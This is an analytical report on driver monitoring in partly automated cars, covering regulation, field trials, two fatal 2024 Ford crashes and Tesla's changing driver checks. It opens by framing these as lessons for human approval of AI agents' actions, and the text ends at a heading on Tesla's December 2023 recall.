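# Commercial pressure and required human oversight: driver monitoring in partly automated cars and its lessons for AI agents

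## What must a driver do when the car steers itself, and who sets the rules?

Partly automated cars steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches, but they depend on a human driver who watches the road and can take over at once. Many have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and responds when the driver is not. Over the past decade, carmakers and regulators have tightened these checks at some times and loosened them at others. Commercial pressure is the incentive to weaken a check because it may reduce sales, usage or revenue, or delay a product's launch. How much of the loosening it caused is an open question. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting in software or the world. Their vendors also choose how often a person must approve what the system does.

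### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. For supervision, the most important difference between the levels is who must watch the road.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the car both steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch. PAVE (2026), a public-education group on automated vehicles, reproduces SAE's wording: "You must constantly supervise these support features." At Level 3, the car monitors the road while the feature is on, and the person in the driver's seat must drive when the feature requests it. At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to be ready to drive, but the system works only within limited areas. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes vehicle standards and oversees recalls, summarizes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor" at Level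 2 and "you ride" at Level 4.

Letting go of the wheel does not change the level. Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways, but it is still a Level 2 system because the driver must keep watching the road. A level describes whichever feature is on, not the whole car, so the same vehicle can operate at Level 2 on a highway and at a lower level in town.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the role the human is meant to have under the system's design, not by what people actually do. A driver who ignores the road while the car keeps its distance from traffic still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

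### Checking hands and checking eyes

A car has to infer a driver's attention from something a sensor can measure, and carmakers have mostly used the hands and eyes.

The steering-torque check uses a sensor to measure the twisting force that the driver's hands apply to the wheel. If the sensor registers no force for a set time, which is 15 seconds in BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the car shows a reminder. Force is an imperfect measure of attention, because a driver can grip the wheel while reading a phone, and a watchful driver with a light touch on a straight road may apply too little force to register. Objects can also stand in for hands. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, tests whether a weight attached to the wheel will satisfy the check. The check is useless in a hands-free mode because the driver doesn't have to hold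 the wheel.

Gaze monitoring uses a cabin camera to track the driver's eyes and head. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the fullest public description of one such system, in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not impose them. The Mach-E's camera sits on top of the steering column, and software assigns the driver's gaze to zones such as the windshield, centre screen, instrument cluster, side windows and footwells. The system counts the driver as attentive only when their gaze is in the windshield zone.

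That is much closer to what matters than torque is, but it leaves gaps. The Mach-E's camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone propped on top of the wheel, in the same line of sight. Ford designed the system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature looks for drowsiness in the way the driver steers, so it works only when the driver is steering. A driver's mind can also wander while their eyes stay on the road. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries share. Its rule for Level 2 systems, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), acknowledges that monitoring picks up physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

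Cameras also sometimes warn drivers who are paying attention. Ford advises customers who get frequent warnings to remove face coverings, avoid dark or reflective sunglasses and sit more upright. In service guidance for some 2025 Explorer and Aviator vehicles, Ford said that seat position and steering-column angle may cause unexpected "Watch the Road" messages, and that it did not expect replacing parts to help. These false warnings make it harder to judge why a company relaxes a threshold. It may be trying to attract buyers or to spare attentive drivers a nuisance, and the software change could look the same in both cases.

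### From the first reminder to the brakes

Ford's *Why am I getting a “Watch the road” warning with BlueCruise?* outlines for customers what happens when a driver looks away. The car shows visual prompts and sounds a chime, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it slows to a stop. The NTSB gives the timings for the 2022 Mach-E.

Suppose a driver in hands-free mode on a highway looks down at the centre screen. After five seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 510 feet, the software classes the driver as distracted and issues the first reminder, a message in the instrument cluster and a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument cluster, the message appears alone and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver's eyes stay off the road, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes, slowing to 10 km/h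 (about 6 mph) if the lane lines are visible and there is no vehicle ahead, or stopping completely if the lane lines are not visible.

The strictness of driver monitoring depends a good deal on what resets the timer. In the Mach-E, a 0.2-second glance at the road was normally enough. A driver could therefore, in principle, look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2, and repeat the cycle indefinitely without a reminder, with eyes off the road 96 percent of the time. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives new cars safety ratings, asks cars seeking its top marks to warn the driver after three seconds of continuous looking away, and also when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. Both designs track the driver's eyes, and much of the difference in strictness comes from the time limits set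 in the software.

### Why watching is hard

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine by a person who has come to rely on it. The term is a little unfair because it suggests laziness, when the task itself makes attention hard to sustain. A driver who steers notices a lapse of a few seconds because the car drifts, but one who supervises a competent system gets almost no such feedback. Hour after hour, the result is the same whether or not the driver watches, and the driver learns that the car can handle this stretch of road. The NTSB cites decades of research across several industries for its view that people are poorly suited to this task. It distinguishes unintended mind-wandering from deliberate misuse, such as texting. A reminder has to deal with both.

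The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that an automated drive can go from normal to fatal within several seconds, while a driver who has stopped paying attention can take tens of seconds to understand the situation again.

The drafters at UNECE expect that as a system improves, drivers will trust it more and, over time, supervise it less. If they are right, a check that was adequate for a clumsy system may be inadequate for a better one, even though nobody has loosened the check.

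### Who can impose a check

A carmaker may choose to fit a strict check on the driver. If it does not, outsiders can push it to do so in four ways, which differ in what they can compel and when they take effect.

Type approval, the system European countries use, acts earliest, because an authority must certify that a type of vehicle complies with the rules before the maker can sell it. For a Level 2 system under Regulation 171, the maker provides documentation and a representative vehicle. The assessment combines a design audit, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of the cars once they are in use. The authority can also insist on details of how the car monitors the driver. The regulation's original version requires the car to monitor both hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds of looking away, and looking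 at the dashboard counts as looking away. If the car has to carry out its response to an unavailable driver more than once, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip. The weakness of type approval is that someone has to write the rule first, and UNECE's drafters describe theirs as filling a gap after more capable systems had already begun to reach the market.

The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards. NHTSA (2020) explains that the agency does not approve vehicles before sale. It typically buys and tests new vehicles that their makers have already certified. Makers don't have to run the government's own tests and can use simulation or engineering analysis instead, provided they exercise reasonable care. But they can only certify against a standard that exists, and there is none for driver monitoring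 in Level 2 cars.

NHTSA's remaining tool is the recall, which it can use against a safety defect whether or not the vehicle breaks a standard. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* defines such a defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. The agency gathers complaints and data, investigates, and can request and finally order a recall, in which the maker must repair, replace or refund at no charge to the owner. The maker can contest the order in federal court, where the agency bears the burden of proof. Makers start most recalls themselves, before NHTSA is involved. The power is considerable, but it addresses defects in cars already on the road, and "unreasonable risk" is a much less specific design target for engineers than "five seconds".

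Consumer safety ratings are not binding on carmakers. Euro NCAP can withhold its top marks from a car without eye tracking, and in the United States IIHS and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports now rate Level 2 systems. The ratings' influence depends on whether buyers care and whether makers want to advertise the score. Ratings can change faster than laws and set more detailed criteria, as the ten-seconds-in-thirty rule shows. But the NTSB noted that IIHS and Consumer Reports reached different assessments of some of the same vehicles. Both had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, but the NTSB still found serious weaknesses in its driver monitoring.

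Liability in court usually comes last, after someone has been hurt. An injured person or a bereaved family can sue the driver for failing to watch, or the maker for selling a system whose check on the driver was too weak. In the United States, meeting every federal standard does not by itself protect a maker from such a suit. A successful plaintiff ordinarily wins money rather than a redesign, so a suit affects the check only if the maker fears the next verdict. That fear may be strong, but outsiders cannot easily observe it.

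### Changing a check after the sale

These routes took shape when a car was more or less finished when it left the factory. Many cars now receive over-the-air updates, which are software downloads over a cellular or Wi-Fi connection. Because software largely determines how strict a check is, a maker can change overnight how long a car waits before reminding the driver, even in cars bought years ago. Owners may learn of the change from the release notes or from how the car behaves.

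In Europe, Regulation 171 provides for an identifier for the software that affects a vehicle's approval, to help keep track of changes. It also has a procedure for extending an approval when the maker modifies the vehicle type. In the United States, a maker doesn't need permission before releasing new software, though NHTSA can still pursue the new version as a defect, and the remedy for a recall can also be a download. A safety rating describes the version of the software that the testers drove.

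Updates are also part of how Ford sells the feature. Hands-free BlueCruise requires a subscription once any trial or included period ends, and Ford reported in *BlueCruise Technology Designed for Trust Driver Collaboration* that each major update had increased usage. Ford therefore has a continuing financial interest in how pleasant the system is to use, though this does not establish that any update made the monitoring laxer.

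### Duty, check and behaviour

People who say that supervision of these cars has weakened may mean that any of three things has weakened. The first is the oversight requirement, the written duty to supervise, which comes from traffic law and the maker's instructions. Regulation 171 binds makers, and its drafters state that they did not intend it to set requirements for drivers. The second is the technical check, which includes the sensors, the thresholds and what the car does when the driver fails to respond. The third is what drivers do with their eyes and hands.

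Each can change independently of the others. A maker can double the interval between reminders without changing the owner's manual. Drivers can learn to satisfy a stricter check without paying more attention, or they can pay less attention under the same check as the car improves. Before a fatal crash in San Antonio in February 2024, the Ford driver was clearly required to watch the road but looked at it for about one of the last five seconds, while the monitoring software classed him as attentive.

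"Loosening" and "tightening" should refer to changes in the check that make it less or more demanding for the user. Release notes and recall filings are good evidence of such changes, but poor evidence of whether drivers watched the road more or less as a result. Finding that out requires recordings of drivers.

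## Does driver monitoring keep drivers attentive?

The best recordings of drivers come from field trials. Researchers fit a car with cameras, lend it to a volunteer for about a month, and then code what the driver was doing moment by moment. Each trial below had fewer than 30 participants, and the researchers never compared drivers with monitoring on to drivers with monitoring off. The trials therefore show fairly well how people behave in monitored cars, but they are much weaker evidence of how the same people would have behaved without monitoring.

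### What drivers do when the car steers

For IIHS's *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and others lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and the others drove a Range Rover Evoque that controlled only its speed. In the first two weeks, the Volvo drivers were no more likely to handle a phone, use the car's screen or take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on than when they drove manually, but in the last two weeks they were more likely to do so.

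In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) went back to those ten Volvo drivers, whom they called group A, and added two new groups, for a total of 29 people. They measured how much of their highway driving time above 25 mph the drivers spent on tasks that need the eyes or hands, such as using a phone, working the centre screen, eating or grooming.

| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
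|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B at first did fewer things besides driving with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, but by the end of the month they did more. Group C did about twice as much from the start.

The last column is a reason for caution, because group B's 24.7 percent comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people. Nearly all of that group's non-driving activity was eating, grooming and similar tasks, and none was phone manipulation. In the researchers' model, group B's odds of doing something else in the last two weeks were 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, a difference too large to be explained by chance. For group A the odds were 21 percent higher, which could easily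 be chance. Group C's odds were clearly higher in the first two weeks but not in the last two, partly because its members had also become more distracted when driving manually.

Drivers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they chose the easiest stretches of road, the road, rather than the system, may explain some of the extra eating and phone use. The researchers also counted tasks, which are not quite the same as inattention. Group C spent 9 percent of its highway time holding a phone, but a person can hold a phone while watching the road.

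Other researchers have measured where drivers look, which is a more direct measure of the danger than how often they eat. The NTSB cites two field studies, by Gaspar and Carney (2019) and by Morando and colleagues (2021), that found drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were longer under partial automation. The second study looked at Tesla's Autopilot.

Some evidence points the other way. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), which combined experiments, field observation and a survey, suggests that drivers may at first be more attentive under Level 2 than in manual driving. After about six weeks of use on undemanding roads, their attention falls below its level in manual driving. Groups A and B showed a similar pattern over a shorter period. New users may watch the system because they don't yet trust it.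 If so, an afternoon's trial will make Level 2 look safer than it is for someone who has owned the car for a year.

Owners describe the same tendency in themselves. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users each of General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things at the wheel with the system on, and they thought doing so was safer than when driving manually.

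The groups differed widely in how much they trusted the car. According to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022), an early report of the survey, 53 percent of Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, though none of the three vehicles was. The NTSB, citing the later paper, gives the Super Cruise figure as 52 percent.

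Super Cruise is hands-free, which may partly explain its users' confidence. But Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist both required hands on the wheel, and their users were still 30 points apart. The NTSB suggests that marketing may contribute to such misunderstandings. It is also possible that people who want a self-driving car buy the brand that seems closest to one. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

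### What drivers learn from reminders

The most detailed study of reminders is *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers lent 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month each, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers by checking steering torque and did not use the cars' cabin cameras for this purpose.

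A reminder began silently, with a message on the centre screen and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added a tone, then two tones. In the last stage, which the researchers call a lockout, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down, and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the 14 drivers received 3,858 reminders, or one every 3.2 miles. At highway speed, that is roughly one every three minutes. The NTSB cites the 3.2-mile figure as the average distance between first warnings for having hands off the wheel, and uses it to show how far real driving departs from the owner's manual. But in 52 percent of the first-stage reminders for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the reminder began, and the sensor had not registered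 enough force. Many of the reminders therefore went to drivers who were obeying the instruction, at least with their hands.

Over the month, the drivers' rate of first-stage reminders rose 26 percent, from 262 per thousand miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth. The rate of reminders that went beyond the first stage fell 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per thousand miles. Drivers also responded to first-stage reminders about 0.4 seconds faster.

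Mueller and colleagues explain that drivers learned the sequence, including how long they could do something else before the car made a noise, and used that time. The share of reminders that found a hand on the wheel fell from 80 percent in the first week to 43 percent in the fourth. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and on activities unrelated to driving. The reminders did not prevent drivers from watching the road less, but they seem to have worked better at stopping long lapses, because drivers who had learned the sequence seldom let it run on.

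The reminders did have a modest immediate effect. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for about 48 percent of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder to hold it, and for 35 percent of the ten seconds after they had responded and the reminder ended.

This evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers coded behaviour only around reminders, so they can't say what drivers did in the long stretches between them. Poor light and sunglasses made drivers' glances unreadable in about a third of the first-stage cases. Only 72 reminders went beyond the first stage, 38 of them in the first week and nine in the fourth, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger than 64 percent. Every driver had the same reminders, so inattention might have grown more without them. Drivers also became familiar with the car and its reminders at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

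Unlike a reminder, a lockout means the driver loses use of the automation. In the owner survey, regular users described ordinary reminders as mildly annoying but found measures such as lockouts far more unpleasant. In the Tesla trial, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. That is encouraging, but only four drivers had any lockouts, and one of them had 12 of the 16, so a change in very few people's habits could have produced the drop.

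Mueller and colleagues are optimistic about their findings. They argue that robust safeguards can teach safer habits, since drivers evidently learn the rules that a car enforces. The argument is reasonable, but drivers also learn the tolerances that engineers build into those rules, and can adapt to a lenient timer as easily as to a strict one.

The Volvo trial doesn't settle whether stronger warnings helped. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial. The first update made the automatic steering cut out less often. The second gave the reminder to hold the wheel a clearer symbol, a change of colour from amber to red, and increasingly urgent tones. Group C drove after both updates and was the most distracted of the three groups. But its members also drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups, and their training had emphasized the system's benefits. The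 NTSB treats the result as evidence that longer uninterrupted steering leads people to do more things other than driving. Reagan and colleagues also think the updates probably mattered, but they acknowledge the other differences between the groups.

### San Antonio: a driver who kept resetting the timer

Both the Tesla and the Volvo inferred attention from the steering wheel. Gaze monitoring should do better, and two fatal crashes in 2024 left unusually full records of how one such system, Ford's, performed. These crashes can show how gaze monitoring fails, but nobody has reliable figures on how often it does. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and the NTSB believes the federal database of such crashes is incomplete.

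On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it shortly before. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

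The driver had to spot the Honda because the car's own safety systems were weak in this situation. Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control did not slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford had chosen this design to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect automatic emergency braking of that generation to recognize a stationary car with enough confidence in such conditions.

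The driver was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. That makes four seconds away and one second on the road. (One passage of the NTSB's report puts the time on the road at 0.4 seconds in total, but the glance-by-glance list adds up to 1.0.)

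Ford's five-second timer reset whenever the driver looked at the road, however briefly. It reached 1.4 seconds, then 1.6, then 1.0, returning to zero each time. The longest glance away from the road used less than a third of the allowance. The software gave no reminder and classed the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

Each glance away from the road here was ordinary and lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for built-in screens recommend. But the looks back at the road were too short to be of much use. In an experiment by Wolfe and others (2019), which the NTSB cites, people could spot a sudden hazard in less than half a second of road video, but half of the clips contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1 percent of scenes, which is more like real driving, viewers of brief clips missed 57 percent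 of them. A driver on a quiet highway at night does not expect a parked car in the middle lane. He also has to work out that the shape ahead is not moving, mainly from how fast it appears to grow.

The record from before the last five seconds has gaps, but a separate data programme logged two reminders, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each means that the driver had just looked away for five continuous seconds, or eight if he was looking at the instrument cluster.

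| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From 34–37 to 29 | Away from the road | Reminder at 29 seconds |
| From 29 to 13–16 | Unknown | None |
| From 13–16 to 8 | Away from the road | Reminder at 8 seconds |
| From 8 to 5 | Unknown | None |
| From 5 to 0 | Away for 4.0 seconds, on the road for 1.0 | Recorded glances |

The NTSB adds these up to between 14 and 20 seconds away from the road in the last 30. That is slightly too high, because most of the first stretch came before the 30 seconds began. The known total within those 30 seconds is about 10 to 13 seconds.

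The driver did not reach Euro NCAP's three-second limit on continuous looking away in the last five seconds either, but before then that limit would have triggered warnings sooner. If he was looking at the centre screen, as he later said he might have been, the warning at 8 seconds would have come at about 10 seconds, some 200 feet further back.

Euro NCAP's ten-seconds-in-thirty rule fits the case better. The driver's known time looking away from the road reached ten seconds by either method of counting, and none of his glances at the road in the last five seconds lasted close to the two seconds needed to reset the count.

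Whether the warning would have sounded depends on where the driver looked during the gaps in the car's glance record. If he looked at the road for two full seconds at some point between 8 and 5 seconds before impact, the count would have restarted and reached only four seconds when he hit the Honda. If he took such a look only in the earlier gap, the known total afterwards would be between 9 and 12 seconds, which is too close to the limit to tell. The crash is good evidence that Ford's rule could miss a dangerous pattern, but weaker evidence that Euro NCAP's rule would have caught this one in time.

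It is also uncertain what one more warning would have done. When the second reminder came, the Honda was already in view, nearly 900 feet ahead. The driver evidently looked up, because the warnings did not escalate, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. He later told Ford that he did not recall any alerts and that he "was definitely paying attention to the road". He may have been sincere, since a person who looks up every second or two can easily feel that he is paying attention.

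### Philadelphia: a camera that mistook a phone for the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another 2022 Mach-E in hands-free mode ran into two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

Throughout the last five seconds before impact, the software placed the Ford driver's gaze in the windshield zone and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But the single photograph the camera saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone.

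The investigators put a volunteer in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held in his line of sight to the road. Every time he looked at it, the system classified his gaze as in the windshield zone. The camera faces the driver, so it can estimate where the eyes are pointing but can't see what lies between the driver's face and the road. A stricter timer would not have helped, because the software had classified her eyes as on the road the whole time. Euro NCAP's criteria separately require systems to detect phone use, including a phone held up at the wheel.

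The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using her phone, and that the system would have allowed her to do so without a reminder. Its investigators never obtained the phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, but they would not show the use of other apps.

She was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. Ford did not design its monitoring to detect impairment from alcohol or drugs, and a drunk driver with no phone might have looked straight at the stopped cars and still reacted too late.

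Speed was also a cause. The Ford was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Because of the shape of the road, the driver had a clear view of the stopped cars for at most about five seconds. At the speed limit, she would have had nearly eight. Another car that swerved out of the way just ahead of her may have shortened her view further. The NTSB also found that the car's collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

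With so many causes, it is hard to say how much the camera's mistake contributed. The NTSB criticized Ford's monitoring in its findings on both crashes, but its statements of probable cause do not list the monitoring as a contributing factor in either. For San Antonio, the NTSB named the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system, the car's failure to detect the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. For Philadelphia, it named the driver's impairment, distraction, overreliance, and speed, and Ford's system permitting that speed. It is far easier for an investigator to show that a better monitor would have issued a warning than to show that the warning would have prevented the crash.

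The two cases need different fixes. In San Antonio, the camera read the driver's eyes correctly, but the software applied a lenient rule, which Ford could change with new code. In Philadelphia, the reading was wrong, and the camera's position limits how far software alone can correct it. The NTSB recommended both improvements in 2026.

### Keeping the driver involved

The NTSB wants better alerts, but it also argues that instructions and warnings have limited effect on drivers who have stopped paying attention. It says a stronger approach is to design the automation so that the driver stays involved.

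Its main example is shared steering. Many lane-centring systems hold the car firmly in the middle of the lane and treat a push on the wheel as a sign that the driver wants to take over. With shared steering, the system gives way to a light push and keeps helping. The car then follows its lane less precisely, and the driver can feel it wander a little. According to Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), cited by the NTSB, this keeps drivers engaged. Feeling the imperfect steering gives them a reason to keep contributing and restores some of the feedback that full lane centring takes away.

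Shared steering could plausibly keep drivers engaged, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that drivers lose attention. The NTSB reports that shared steering improves engagement but doesn't say by how much. The Volvo trial gives a small reason for doubt. Volvo told Reagan and colleagues that its updates had also let drivers steer more before lane centring dropped out, to keep them involved, but Group C, which drove with both updates, was the most distracted. The same updates made the automatic steering more continuous, so the two changes may have worked against each other.

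Other designs rely less on the driver's attention. Ford limits its hands-free mode to mapped highways, and the NTSB approves. The agency would also like such systems to adapt to conditions, for instance by allowing less speeding or giving earlier reminders in a work zone. The Mach-E did neither in Philadelphia. The driver could have switched on an optional speed control that takes account of posted limits, but even that let drivers set a speed 20 mph above the limit. Lower speeds help whether the driver is distracted, drunk or slow to react, and the car doesn't have to identify the problem.

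Shared steering works only while the driver is holding the wheel, however it is adjusted. BlueCruise already allowed drivers to make small corrections without switching the system off. But in San Antonio the driver's hands were off the wheel, and in Philadelphia the driver's forearms seem to have been resting on it. Both drivers were using a mode that let them stop steering. A carmaker that offers such a mode has to rely on the camera, the timer and the alerts to keep the driver involved.

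## How have Tesla's driver checks changed since 2015?

Tesla released Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, in October 2015 and has changed how it checks on drivers many times since, mostly through over-the-air updates. No other carmaker has as long a record of such changes, and crash investigations and a recall have made many of the details public.

### The first wheel check and the Williston crash

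NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) describes how the early check worked. Autopilot checked for small twisting forces on the steering wheel and also counted use of the turn signal or cruise-control stalk as a sign that the driver was engaged. The wait before the first reminder depended on the car's speed, the traffic, and the road's class and curvature. That reminder was a message on the display. A chime followed 15 seconds later, and a more pronounced chime ten seconds after that. If the driver still did nothing for five seconds, the car slowed gradually in its lane.

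A driver who ignored every warning had 30 seconds from the first message until the car began to slow down. Touching the wheel cleared the warnings, and Autopilot kept running. Tesla told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on anywhere.

On 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot struck a semitrailer on a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the official investigation, reports that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. Fortune (2017) reported that the car showed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime. The car detected his hands only after a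 warning.

The sensor may have missed a light touch, so 25 seconds is not an exact measure of how long Brown held the wheel. But it is fairly clear that he responded when the car reminded him and otherwise did little that the sensor could register. Judging by the warnings, the sequence never reached the stage at which the car slows. The check had worked as Tesla designed it, and Brown still did not brake or steer. NHTSA calculated that the trailer should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, and a later analysis put the figure at 10.4 seconds. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), his last action was to set the cruise control to 74 mph, one minute and 51 seconds before impact.

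Tesla tightened the check four months later, in September 2016. Its version 8.0 software changed the timing of the reminders and locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive if they did not respond adequately. Until then, drivers could go through the warnings any number of times without penalty. NHTSA doesn't define an adequate response, so it is unclear whether Brown would have been locked out after his six chimes.

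The wheel check must predate the September 2016 update, because Brown's car was already warning him that May to keep his hands on the wheel. BGR's *Tesla's Autopilot Is Making Headlines Once Again For All The Wrong Reasons* is therefore wrong to date the check to that update.

Tesla made the change during an NHTSA investigation that opened on 28 June 2016 and closed on 19 January 2017. The agency found no defect in the 43,781 cars covered, but said that closing the case was not a finding that none existed. It also noted that the lockout reinforced the need for drivers to pay attention. Seven years later, NHTSA judged the same basic check much more harshly.

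The NTSB was already more critical. At its September 2017 meeting on the Williston crash, investigator Ensar Becic called steering torque "a poor surrogate for monitoring driving engagement".

### Eye tracking: rejected, then adopted

In May 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla's engineers had discussed adding eye tracking, a more direct measure of attention, and more steering-wheel sensors to Autopilot, but that the company had rejected both. Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018) gives the reported reasons as cost and doubts about effectiveness. Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost* adds a concern about annoying drivers. The Journal's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, said that some developers had been worried about drivers' attention as far back as 2015.

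Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the story false and wrote that Tesla had rejected eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost". He thus confirmed that Tesla had considered eye tracking and turned it down, and disputed only the reason. In a statement quoted by BGR, Tesla said it bases its decisions on safety and "the best customer experience".

By then the Model 3 had a cabin camera facing the driver. SlashGear's *Smarter Autopilot Attention Tracking Reportedly Vetoed By Tesla Execs* notes that Tesla had confirmed the camera in August 2017 but would not explain what it was for. The price of the camera therefore can't explain why the Model 3 lacked gaze monitoring in 2018. Tesla would still have had to develop software that worked at night and with many different faces, and Musk may have meant that nobody had yet made such software work well enough.

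In June 2018, Tesla made the wheel reminders more frequent. Owners reported reminders about every 30 seconds in some conditions, and many complained. A Model X on Autopilot had crashed in Mountain View, California, that March, killing its driver, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the crash prompted the change. The public evidence for this change is thinner than for the others because it rests largely on what owners noticed. Later trial data fit their accounts. Brown's car showed a visual warning about once every five minutes, while the 2020 Model 3s in Mueller and colleagues' trial gave a reminder about once every three minutes. This comparison is rough because the roads and drivers were different.

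Tesla began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers in Model 3 and Model Y cars in May 2021. Until then, Autopilot had checked drivers in those cars only through the steering wheel. Tesla told owners in the release notes that the camera could detect inattention and alert them. The wheel reminders continued. The update came about six weeks after a fatal crash in Spring, Texas, in which police at first believed that nobody had been in the driver's seat, though the NTSB later found that somebody had been. Here too, the timing is at most weak evidence that the crash prompted the update.

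### A promise of fewer reminders, and an order from NHTSA

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's more capable system, which also makes turns and obeys traffic signals but is still Level 2. On 31 December 2022, a Tesla enthusiast proposed on Twitter that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with the test version of FSD should be able to turn off the wheel reminder. Musk agreed and said an update would come in January.

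The proposal treats experience as a reason for less supervision. Experienced users do know better where the system tends to fail, but in the field trials, experience was associated with watching the road less. A mileage threshold would therefore reduce supervision for the drivers who had had the most time to become complacent.

In June 2023, an independent researcher who examines Tesla's software reported a hidden setting that removed the wheel reminders. On 26 July, NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain why it had created the setting and how many cars had it. The agency wrote that the setting let people use Autopilot for long periods without a prompt to apply force to the wheel, and that this could make drivers less attentive. Tesla's reply is confidential, so the public can't tell whether the company had installed the setting in a handful of test cars or was preparing to give it to customers.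 Musk's post concerned the same reminder, but that doesn't prove the setting was the update he had promised.

### The recall of December 2023

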